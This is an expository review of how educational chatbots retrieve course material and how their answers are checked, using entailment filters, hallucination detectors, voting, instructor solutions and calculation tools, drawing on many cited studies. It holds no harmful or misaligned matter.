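In *EduMod-LLM*, Mittal, Khare and colleagues (2026) tested the separate parts of a course assistant on forum questions from a large data science course at the University of California, Berkeley. For 111 questions about assignments, people identified the relevant documents. The researchers then measured what share of these documents each retrieval method returned.

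| Search method | Found in top result | Found in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings | 44.1% | 52.3% |
| OpenAI embeddings with keyword search | 46.0% | 72.1% |
| Embeddings, reranked by GPT-4o | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| Structure-aware search | 78.4% | 94.6% |

The structure-aware method splits an assignment where each question begins, so each question stays with its solution. It then summarises the pieces, and summarises those summaries, to build something like a table of contents. To search, a language model picks the most promising summaries at the top and works down to the relevant piece. Mittal and colleagues credit both the splitting and the summaries for the improvement, but their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

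Better search did not clearly produce better answers. An LLM judge scored the factual accuracy of answers to 1,000 questions from 1 to 5. Seven answering models averaged between 4.50 and 4.65, so the choice of model made little difference. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the structure-aware search mattered most, but they don't report answer scores with and without it. Their full system scored 4.65, against 4.55 for an older assistant, but the two also used different answering models and different ways of choosing which documents to consult, so search alone may not explain the difference.

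Retrieval can fail when students refer to tasks by number. Shen, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students*, found that about 35% of the questions on another data science course's forum concerned a specific project, quiz or exam question. Students often gave only a label such as "P2 Q10". An embedding captures little meaning from such a short label, and keyword search misses the task if the file uses "Project 2 Question 10" instead.

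The researchers therefore added a step before the search. A small language model converts the student's reference into a standard form, and ordinary code looks up the full text of that question. The model identified the right question, or correctly found that there was none, in 91% to 100% of posts, depending on the type of post. The complete tutor, which used GPT-4, answered 76 of 91 posts correctly and helpfully.

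A search can also find the right topic and return the wrong kind of passage. A student who asks what a "natural key" is in a database needs the definition, but a longer passage that discusses keys may rank higher. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (Brisson, Segarra and Smits, 2026) found that searching by similarity alone did not reliably return the kind of passage the instructor would have used. In its system, the instructor labels each passage by concept and purpose, and fixed rules use those labels to select passages. In a test on 195 real questions, about 73% of the concepts and intentions the rules identified were correct, but the rules missed many others. They also depend on an instructor willing to label the whole course.

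Sometimes the course material doesn't contain the answer, and better ranking of passages can't fix that. *EduGuard* (2026) examined a sample of errors from the programming tutor it describes and found that the most common cause was course passages without enough detail about a particular error message or assignment.

### Questions that need several passages

Answering "Can I hand in Assignment 2 on Sunday?" requires at least two facts, the deadline and the late policy. They may be in different documents, and the passage about the late policy may not mention Assignment 2.

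In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on questions that required two to four facts from news articles. The top ten retrieved passages contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. This failure is dangerous because the model receives relevant text and can easily answer from incomplete evidence. It might tell a student that the course accepts late work without mentioning that Assignment 2 is an exception.

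Larger embedding models may not remove the problem. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that the length of an embedding limits how many different sets of passages a search can return as its top results. In their tests, even leading embedding models failed on very simple questions designed around this limit.

Splitting can also remove the context a passage needs. "Submissions close on Friday at 5 pm" is ambiguous without the name of the assignment. Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar difficulty with questions that identified a research paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Five models all scored higher when given all 11 candidate papers in full than when given only selected passages. Adding the titles, abstracts and section labels back to the passages helped four of the five. The test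 had only 38 answerable questions, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

For a short syllabus, the simplest remedy may be to give the model the whole document for every question about logistics and to search only the longer readings. That doesn't extend to an entire course library. *SagaScale* (2026), a test based on full-length novels, found that accuracy fell as books got longer, whether models read the text directly or searched it. Nearly all models did better with repeated searches than with a single search. A course chatbot with that ability could look up the deadline, then search again for the late policy if the question also required it.

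### Follow-up questions

A search that would otherwise work can fail on a follow-up question. After an explanation of net present value, a business student might ask CourseChat, "Can you show me that with numbers?" Those words alone don't identify a topic, so the search may return any page with a worked example.

When a student asks for an example of "that", CourseChat's follow-up resolver uses the recent conversation to identify the topic and adds it to the search. The language model still receives the student's original wording, which includes the request for an example. CourseChat uses the chatbot's earlier replies to identify the topic but not as course evidence, because a mistake in one answer could otherwise become the source for the next.

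Shapiro and Lindemann tested the resolver with 20 prepared dialogues per course, which included 60 follow-up questions. In five courses, the previous version kept the intended topic in 23% to 40% of follow-ups. The new version did so in 90% to 100%, with no change to the language model. In a sixth course, the figure rose from 52% to 100%.

For the five courses, the researchers tested the old resolver on its own and the new one in the running system, so the results are not fully comparable. In the sixth course, they tested both in the running system, and the improvement was also large. They warn that repeated development on the same dialogues may improve results on those dialogues without helping with new ones. The system can also keep the topic and still not find a useful passage, and 93 of the 400 turns in the five courses still ended without a match.

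### Real citations, wrong answers

Shapiro and Lindemann also audited replies to ten requests about textbook material. Every citation led to a real passage, but the sources supported only three of the replies. Four missed evidence available in the course material, two contradicted their source, and one was partly supported.

The researchers chose the ten requests to diagnose problems, so seven in ten is not CourseChat's error rate. They describe the audit as "agent-reviewed", which presumably means that an AI agent did the grading, and faculty ratings were still pending. Still, the audit shows that a reply can contain the expected keywords and a working citation and yet get the textbook wrong. CourseChat had passed all 12 earlier automated checks, which looked for those keywords and citations.

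Commercial products have the same weakness. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports that 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources. Even a correct citation may give only part of the evidence. When Banerjee and colleagues asked questions that depended on two facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited one of them 65% of the time and the other only 21%, but GPT-5 cited each at least 95% of the time.

Requiring citations can also block useful answers. The Tel Aviv tutor matches quotations in its draft to the retrieved passages so that it can link to the right page or moment in a lecture video. In a pilot with 2,107 queries, 21% failed, and Reicher and colleagues attribute 85% of those failures, about 380 queries, to quotations that the software couldn't match. Some of those drafts may have been good answers with a slightly altered quotation.

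Better search would not fix the two contradictions in CourseChat's audit, which are a different problem from the four missed passages. In a separate test, Shapiro and Lindemann gave the model fixed passages for 12 cases, so search could not affect the result. The model still made incorrect accounting claims and attributed an equation to an exercise that did not contain it. An experimental setup with a larger model corrected some of these errors but turned a qualified statement about the benefits of holding cash into a guarantee. That answer passed an automatic check that its quotations matched the source.

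## How can an answer be checked against its source before a student sees it?

Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can misreport it. Some course chatbots therefore compare the draft answer with the retrieved passages before showing it to the student. This check can block a draft that gives a date found nowhere in the course material.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Most of these filters use an entailment check, for which Taneja and colleagues define three possible results. A text entails a statement if the statement follows from it, contradicts the statement if the opposite follows, and is otherwise neutral.

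Suppose the retrieved passage reads "Assignment 2 is due on Friday 16 October. Submit it on Gradescope."

| Statement in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| Assignment 2 is due in October. | Entailment |
| Assignment 2 is due on Wednesday 14 October. | Contradiction |
| You can work on Assignment 2 in pairs. | Neutral |

The statement about pairs may well be true, but it is an unsupported claim because the passage doesn't mention pairs.

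A small classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of choosing among these three labels, can make the comparison. It gives each label a probability, and the builder decides how high the entailment probability must be before a statement counts as supported. The builder can instead prompt a general-purpose language model to check whether the passages imply the statement.

### One verdict for the whole answer

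Jill Watson uses a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, to both draft and check answers. After GPT-3.5 drafts an answer from a set of passages, Jill Watson prompts it again with the same passages and the complete draft to check whether the passages imply the draft. If they don't, Jill Watson still shows the draft, but with a low-confidence warning that encourages students to check the answer themselves.

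Taneja and colleagues chose a simple prompt for Jill Watson's entailment check because it caught the largest share of unsupported answers in their trials, but they don't report that share. Their 150-question test doesn't isolate the check's contribution, and the first classroom deployment, in fall 2023, did not include the warning. Their work therefore shows how to build such a check, but not how well it works.

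A student also learns very little from a single verdict on the whole answer. If one of four statements is unsupported, the warning covers all four, and the student can't tell which one to check.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A finer check splits the draft into claims, each stating one fact, and tests them separately. The support score is then

support score = supported claims / all claims

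Suppose a chatbot drafts this answer: "Assignment 2 is due on Friday 16 October. Submit it on Gradescope. You can work in pairs. Late work loses 10% a day." If the passages support every claim except the one about pairs, the score is 3/4. The system could delete that claim and keep the rest.

The score weights every claim equally, so it would also be 0.75 if the unsupported claim were the deadline, which matters far more to the student.

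The programming tutor in *EduGuard* checks each claim in a draft answer by searching the course material again and keeping the three best passages, which may include evidence that the first search missed. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier compares the claim with each passage, and the claim counts as supported if at least one passage entails it with a probability of 0.65 or more. If more than 20% of the claims are unsupported, the model redrafts the answer once, using the classifier's results. If the second draft also fails, the tutor declines to answer and offers guidance instead.

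Under these rules, the tutor would redraft the answer above because one of its four claims (25%) is unsupported. But it would display an answer with a false deadline and four harmless true statements, because one unsupported claim in five is exactly 20%, which is within the limit. The classifier also compares each claim with one passage at a time. It could therefore mark "If you submit Assignment 2 on Sunday, you will lose 20%" as unsupported if the deadline and the late policy are in different passages, even though together they imply it.

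The researchers tested the tutor on 600 questions written by instructors and teaching assistants. The answers came from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model by current standards.

| Who checks the draft | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0% | 86.8% |
| The model that wrote it | 7.7% | 87.4% |
| A separate NLI classifier | 4.9% | 90.1% |

Having a model check its own answers helped less than using a separate classifier. *EduGuard* suggests this is because a model that both writes and checks an answer is prone to the same mistakes in each task.

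The researchers also varied the share of unsupported claims that the tutor would tolerate.

| Unsupported claims tolerated | Unsupported claims remaining | Acceptable drafts refused or redrafted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Tightening the limit from 20% to 10% removed about one more unsupported claim in every hundred, but almost doubled the rate at which the tutor rejected acceptable drafts. Correctness also fell slightly, though this could be due to chance.

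### Different checkers give different error rates

A figure such as 4.9% depends partly on who or what checks the claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two checkers to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool. MiniCheck, a small model built for such checks, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, while an LLM judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, so MiniCheck rejected about one claim in five that the judge accepted.

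A stricter checker isn't necessarily better, because it can reject claims that the source supports. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), the measured rate of unsupported claims in the same outputs rose from about 3% with a lenient checker to between 14% and 18% with a strict one. Much of the increase came from false alarms, as strict checkers accepted only a quarter of the claims that were supported.

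Claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts seem to be especially hard to check. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared entailment scores with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials. The scores correlated weakly with ratings of overall faithfulness (r = 0.30) and most weakly with ratings of unsupported claims.

Sometimes the error comes from how the software uses the classifier's output. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested an NLI classifier on medical claims, including 1,025 for which the source did not contain enough evidence. The system recognised only about 5% of these. In most of the mistakes, the classifier had given "neutral" more than 90% of the probability, but the software compared only entailment with contradiction. For one claim, "neutral" had 97% of the probability. Entailment had slightly more of the remaining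 3% than contradiction did, so the system declared the claim supported.

That mistake would be serious in a course chatbot, because an invented deadline counts as neutral when the syllabus gives no date. The programming tutor avoids it by requiring a high entailment probability.

### Requiring exact quotations

A quotation check needs less judgement. The model has to copy the words that support each claim, and ordinary code checks whether they appear in the passage. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that a real quotation supports the claim.

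*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap with 14 language models and 222 questions about medical guidelines. Code checked the quotations, allowing for small differences in formatting. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim. If they did not, the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had received for quotations that did.

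| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after the search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the shortfall for the first three models came from partial support. A course chatbot would have the same problem if it wrote "Assignment 2 is due on Friday 16 October, on Gradescope" and quoted only the sentence with the date. The last column suggests that Claude Opus 5 was often right but chose quotations that were too narrow. A filter that required full support from the model's own quotations would have rejected about 48% of its claims even though the guidelines supported them.

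Shapiro and Lindemann included a quotation filter in the larger-model setup they tested on CourseChat's 12 fixed cases. The model had to list its sources and exact quotations before answering. Software then checked the format, the sources, the wording of the quotations and the source numbers in the answer. If a draft failed, the software replaced it with a standard reply about missing evidence.

Nine answers passed the filter, and one of them, the false guarantee about holding cash, was materially wrong. The filter withheld the other three. Two of those cases lacked evidence, but the model could have answered the third, a follow-up question, from the passages.

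Twelve cases are too few to estimate an error rate. One wrong answer in nine is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 48%. The experiment also changed the model, the prompt and the answer format together, so it doesn't show what effect the filter had on its own. The new configuration gave better answers than the existing tutor in five cases and worse ones in three, and Shapiro and Lindemann decided not to deploy it.

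### Why good teaching can fail an entailment check

In a separate experiment, Shapiro and Lindemann tested an entailment classifier that would reject an answer if the probability of contradiction passed a threshold. It missed both of the original errors they gave it but detected simplified versions of some errors. This may be because a false statement is harder to recognise when a long explanation surrounds it.

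The classifier also correctly labelled an invented teaching example neutral. This is a problem for any rule that requires the source to entail every sentence, because the rule would reject the example.

Suppose a student asks CourseChat to explain net present value with a numerical example. A good answer might be: "Imagine a machine that costs $1,000 today and pays you $1,200 in a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that payment is worth about $1,091 now, so the net present value is about $91." The textbook contains the formula but neither supports nor contradicts the numbers in this example, so a strict filter would withhold a correct and useful explanation.

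Analogies fail for the same reason. A programming textbook is unlikely to say that a stack works like a pile of plates. Hints and questions, such as "What is the value of *i* after the first pass?", don't state a fact, so the source can't entail them.

Human graders have this difficulty too. In *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, Jia, Cui and colleagues (2024) asked people to label hallucinations in feedback on software project reports. One piece of feedback recommended showing the code in a larger font. The code in the report was small, so the advice was useful, but it still counted as a hallucination because the system had received only the text, without font sizes.

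A filter that rejects only contradictions would let through analogies and invented examples, but also an invented deadline when the syllabus gives no date, because the source contradicts none of them. The filter therefore needs to account for the purpose of each sentence. Shapiro and Lindemann suggest distinguishing concepts that the course supports from openly invented example values, facts that the material doesn't contain, and unjustified guarantees about the real world.

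For questions about logistics, it seems reasonable to require entailment for every claim, because students rarely need an analogy to understand a deadline. For questions about concepts, a filter could require entailment only for definitions and for anything the answer attributes to the course. The filter would then have to recognise "Imagine a machine that costs $1,000" as an example and still check the general statement about discounting that follows. Shapiro and Lindemann have not yet shown that a filter can do this reliably. An entailment check also can't confirm that the $91 is right, which requires redoing the calculation.

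### How accurate are automatic detectors?

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are bad) and recall (the share of bad answers that the detector flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

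Jia, Cui and colleagues tested detectors on 1,430 sentences of generated feedback, about 29% of which contained hallucinations. Without extra training, a natural language inference (NLI) classifier scored 58.1% and GPT-3.5 scored 59.9%. Training on human-labelled sentences raised their scores to 69.8% and 72.1%, respectively.

The detector's score of 72.1% is the average of two F1 scores, 86.9% for recognising faithful sentences and 57.2% for recognising hallucinated ones. The second matters more for a filter, so the average makes the detector look better than it was. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 57.2% would mean that the detector missed about 43% of the hallucinated sentences. The researchers concluded that it was not reliable enough for practical use.

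Those models are now old. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that focuses on the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer. For each one, it finds the most relevant part of the retrieved text and compares the wording, meaning and numerical values. It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence, because a real match should still hold. The researchers used the results to train a language model to mark unsupported items. Average F1 across three test sets, one about car manuals, was between 74% and 77%, depending on the model.

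The focus on names and numbers suits questions about deadlines, but an error is difficult to detect when the chatbot gives Assignment 3's date for Assignment 2. The date does appear in the passage, so the detector has to check which assignment it belongs to.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal calculations to detect invented content. It runs the finished answer through an open model twice, once with the retrieved passages and once without, and compares the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. The numbers should change more for words based on the passages than for invented words. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, turns the difference into a score for each token, and the highest token score is used for the whole answer. Since the open model only analyses the finished text, the method also works for chatbots built on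 closed commercial models.

The detector's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.91 on a public set of answers in which people had marked the hallucinations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. An older detector judged whole answers about as well, but the new one was clearly better at locating the unsupported words, which would allow a chatbot to remove one claim and keep the rest. Furumai and colleagues warn that the new detector may flag useful information that the passages don't contain, so it has the same difficulty with teaching examples as an entailment check.

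Both 2026 detectors use models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so larger models might do better. Neither study tested its detector on a course chatbot's answers.

### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 answers, 10 of which are bad. A filter catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Drafted | Withheld | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 10 | 8 | 2 |
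| Good answers | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 83 |

Bad answers fall from 10% to 2.4% of those displayed. Coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, falls from 100% to 83%, and more than half of the withheld answers are good.

This filter has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8/17, or 47%, which gives an F1 of 59%. That is close to the 57.2% for hallucinated sentences in the 2024 study, yet the filter removes most of the bad answers. A mediocre F1 can therefore be acceptable if the instructor is willing to lose nine good answers to stop eight bad ones. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for deadlines, where a student can look up the date or email the instructor. It is harder to justify for explanations of concepts, which may be the student's only help that evening.

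As the chatbot improves, the filter withholds more good answers for each bad one it stops. If only 20 of 1,000 answers are bad, the same filter stops 16 of them and withholds 98 good ones, about six for every bad one stopped. After an upgrade, a filter that made sense for the older model may need to be loosened or removed.

The calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every bad answer. In practice it will probably miss the subtle ones, such as an explanation that leaves out a condition, and students are likely to miss those too.

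Checking also takes time. CourseChat often needs 6 to 10 seconds to complete an answer, but it can display the text as the model writes it. A filter that may withhold the answer needs the complete draft first, so the student would see nothing during those seconds or during the check that follows. With the programming tutor's method, an answer with five claims requires 15 comparisons between claims and passages, plus a second draft if the first one fails.

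A builder can redraft an answer that the filter flags, or show it with a warning, instead of withholding it. Redrafting can rescue some good answers. A warning leaves the decision to the student, so its effect depends on how students respond. When no student is waiting, a teacher can decide. *TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system that writes quiz and test questions from science curriculum material and scores each one against the retrieved evidence. The system keeps the questions that fail and lists the least supported ones first for a teacher, who can accept, edit or discard them before any student sees them.

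## How can calculations and worked solutions be checked?

An entailment check can't confirm the $91 in the earlier example of the machine, because the textbook contains only the formula for net present value:

NPV = −cost + payment / (1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the payment. Someone has to work out −1,000 + 1,200/1.10. The same is true of most exercises, because instructors set them with numbers that don't appear in the reading.

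A builder can check the result by having the model solve the problem more than once, using a solution supplied by the instructor, or doing the calculation in ordinary software.

### Taking a vote

In self-consistency, the model solves the same problem several times and the software keeps the most common final answer. The idea is that slips tend to lead to different wrong answers, while correct working leads to the same right answer.

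Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested this on textbook problems with the December 2022 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They pasted in each problem without further instructions and used the reply as a worked solution. For the vote, they generated ten replies per problem. Six students grouped the replies by final answer and kept the largest group, choosing at random between tied groups.

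| Subject | Problems | Wrong with one reply | Wrong after a vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

The figures are averages of the six students' counts, so a result can be as low as 2% of 15 problems. Voting almost eliminated the errors in algebra, but the answers to about three of the 24 statistics problems were still wrong.

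Pardos and colleagues also found that people learned from ChatGPT's solutions, with gains statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used human tutors' hints. But the researchers had removed every faulty solution first, so the study did not measure how much the errors would have hurt learning.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the arithmetic of voting still applies. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the model is right with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A majority of three attempts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

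P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 70%, this gives 34.3% + 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If p is 40%, it gives 6.4% + 28.8%, or 35.2%. With eleven attempts, the gap widens to about 92% versus 25%. Voting therefore filters out scattered errors but makes systematic ones more likely to end up as the final answer.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If the model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 10%. That may be why voting worked so well in algebra, where a slip can produce almost any number. The statistics problems were about independent and mutually exclusive events, and a question such as "Are these events independent?" has only one wrong answer.

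A model's average accuracy isn't enough to predict whether voting will help. One model might have a 70% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves 70% of the problems and always fails the rest. Both average 70%, but voting improves only the first model's accuracy.

Real models can repeat the same mistakes when asked a question several times. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) put each question to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 five times. On multiple-choice questions, counting a question as correct only if at least three of the five answers were right raised GPT-4o's score from 56.7% to 57.9% and Claude's from 61.5% to 63.5%. On another type of question, both scores fell by about three percentage points. The models must have repeated most of their mistakes.

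Voting also multiplies the computation required, and it needs answers that software can compare. It works for choosing between $91 and $109, but not between two explanations of why future money is worth less.

### What current models get right

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on ordinary course problems. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), three models from late 2025 averaged between 98.7% and 100% on one set of physics exam questions. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on a course's Python assignments, including the hard ones.

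At that level, some of the remaining "errors" are mistakes by the people who wrote the test. The physics education study traced repeated lost marks on one question to a quirk in the mark scheme. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who audited the marked-down answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on harder physics problems also found faulty evaluations. An instructor whose answer key disagrees with a current model should check both the key and the model's answer.

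Models still do worse on statistics. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92%, GPT-5.4 89% and Claude Opus 4.7 87% on undergraduate questions in *StatEval* (2025), a benchmark whose results include models from 2026. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports lower scores on three multiple-choice statistics exams, from 54.8% for the old Gemini 2.0 to 78.1% for Grok 4.3.

Models are also weaker on questions with figures. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 433 engineering questions. The models scored between 71% and 80% overall, but did much worse on questions that included a figure. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found many perception errors on illustrated college questions, which mostly use abstract sketches. A model that misreads a circuit diagram can do all the algebra that follows correctly and still give the student a wrong answer.

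The newest models still have problems with images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks such as counting objects and reading charts. They kept only tasks that at least one leading model had got wrong, so the scores understate everyday accuracy. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

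Kelly and colleagues also grouped the tasks into families of four close variants and measured how often a model solved all four variants on four attempts each. The top five models averaged 85.8%. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors independently, it would answer all 16 attempts correctly only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶), so the errors must cluster on particular tasks. An instructor is more likely to find them by testing each exercise several times than by sampling answers from the whole course.

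### Giving the model the instructor's solution

For exercises the instructor sets, someone usually has a solution already. If the chatbot is given that solution, it can help the student reach the answer without having to solve the problem itself.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two GPT-4 assistants in a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes used "GPT Base", a plain chat interface that received only the problem. Others used "GPT Tutor", which also received the teachers' solution, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer. A control group had only books and notes.

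One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt for GPT Tutor gave the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, in four steps. It also described a mistake a pupil might make, giving the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, and how to respond. According to the prompt, a pupil who had got as far as 2x − 3y + c = 0 was on the right track and still had to find c.

Without help, GPT-4 often got answers wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right 51% of the time, with logical errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

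| | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (problem only) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (solution, common mistakes, hints only) | 127% higher | no significant difference |

The evidence mostly suggests that GPT Base's wrong answers did not cause the lower exam scores. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, so Bastani and colleagues could test whether pupils did worse on exam problems when GPT-4 had been less reliable on the matching practice problems. Logical errors lowered practice scores but had no significant effect on the matching exam problems. There was only weak evidence of an effect from arithmetic errors. Pupils most often asked GPT Base for the answer, and the researchers conclude that they used it as a crutch.

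The trial changed the information and the teaching style together, so it can't show how much the solutions contributed on their own. The hints may have done most to protect the exam scores. GPT Tutor's large advantage in practice still produced no gain on the exam. Bastani and colleagues say GPT Tutor rarely made mistakes, but they don't give an error rate for it.

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports an error rate for GPT-4 feedback written with the lecturers' solution available. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam online. GPT-4 was given the task, the scoring guidelines and the lecturers' solution, and wrote feedback on each answer. The researchers read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found at least one error in 167 of them, or 7.0%. They counted as an error anything that might mislead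 or confuse a first-year student.

Most of the errors were in feedback to students who needed it. Feedback on incorrect answers contained an error 11.1% of the time, compared with 2.6% for correct answers. A reference solution makes it easy to recognise a matching answer, but explaining a mistake requires working out what the student did.

Thirteen of the 38 tasks produced no errors, while two produced at least 64 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback. In one of those two, students had to read quartiles from a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the data from earlier in the exercise. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had any children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children.

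Some of GPT-4's errors came from the lecturers' solutions. In one task, a regression coefficient of 0.3021 meant that households spent about 0.30 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. The solution said "30 cents", and GPT-4 told ten students that their answer in euros was wrong. In another task, the solution used a shortcut formula for the chi-squared statistic, which measures the association between two variables. GPT-4 displayed that formula 14 times while explaining a different method.

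Voting would do little about errors like these, because GPT-4 repeated them from one student to the next. That repetition also makes them easier to fix. An instructor who tested each task with a few typical right and wrong answers would probably have found the worst two errors before the exam. Adding "This variable is yes or no, not a count" to the solution might have fixed one of them.

A student who uses a different method from the instructor is harder to prepare for. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions. On 1,002 attempts at primary-school word problems, GPT-4o found it 54.5% of the time without a reference solution and 63.6% with one. On more advanced problems, the reference raised its score only from 39.3% to 43.7%.

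This is difficult partly because the two solutions may take different steps. In the researchers' example, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference reaches the answer directly in three. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the reference to follow the student's approach, changing only what was wrong, and then compare this version with the student's. This raised GPT-4o's score on the advanced problems to 49.4%. Whether a model could solve a problem had little bearing on whether it could find the student's mistake. These models are now old, but the finding is a reason not to judge a tutor by its exam results.

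### Running the calculation

A language model can leave the arithmetic to software by writing a short program, such as −1000 + 1200/1.10, instead of predicting the digits of the answer. The chatbot runs the program, gets 90.909, and passes the result back to the model to explain. If a draft already contains a number, the software can compare it with the computed result and reject a draft that gives, for example, $109.

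Checking algebra requires a computer algebra system, which manipulates symbols by fixed rules. It can confirm that y = (2/3)x + 13/3 and 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 describe the same line, so a student who writes either gets credit. It can also check, even without an instructor's solution, that the point (−2, 3) is on the line by substituting it into the second equation, which gives −4 − 9 + 13 = 0.

An LLM judge is less dependable at this. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, used GPT-4 to compare models' algebra answers with a key, then checked its decisions by hand. They found 25 misjudged answers, some of which were the correct value in another form, such as 2/4 instead of 0.5.

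Software guarantees only that the calculation it receives is carried out correctly. Suppose the student's machine pays out after two years, but the model writes the program for one year. The program runs without error and returns $91. The correct result is −1,000 + 1,200/1.10², or about −$8, so a student who relied on the program would recommend buying a machine that loses money.

Errors in setting up a problem can be much more common than errors in arithmetic. In the Turkish trial, about five in six of GPT Base's errors were logical, so a perfect calculator would have raised its accuracy from 51% to about 59% at most, although a computer algebra system might also have caught some invalid steps. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) notes that earlier models made arithmetic slips and broke down in long chains of reasoning, and that the lack of outside tools made both problems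 worse. Today's models make few arithmetic errors on routine problems, so checking the setup probably matters more. The chatbot can help by listing the values it used ("one payment, after one year, at 10%") so the student can compare them with the question.

### Checking generated questions in stages

Course chatbots also write practice questions, and those can go wrong in ways that a wrong sum doesn't cover. Wang and Katsaggelos (2026), in *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, check multiple-choice questions for four faults:

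- the explanation doesn't support the marked answer
- the question doesn't have exactly one valid answer
- the explanation contains a false statement
- a calculation or step of reasoning is wrong.

Each fault scores 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a weighted sum gives the total:

H = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + w₃H₃ + w₄H₄

A generator writes the question, options, answer and explanation. A detector checks them for faults and returns specific feedback, which the generator uses to revise them. The detector also chooses which check to run next. The cycle stops when H is close to zero or has stopped improving. Both components use language models, and the detector also applies fixed rules.

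Wang and Katsaggelos used GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, to generate questions in the style of Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. They report about 50% fewer hallucinations after one round and over 90% fewer after seven, compared with questions generated in a single pass.

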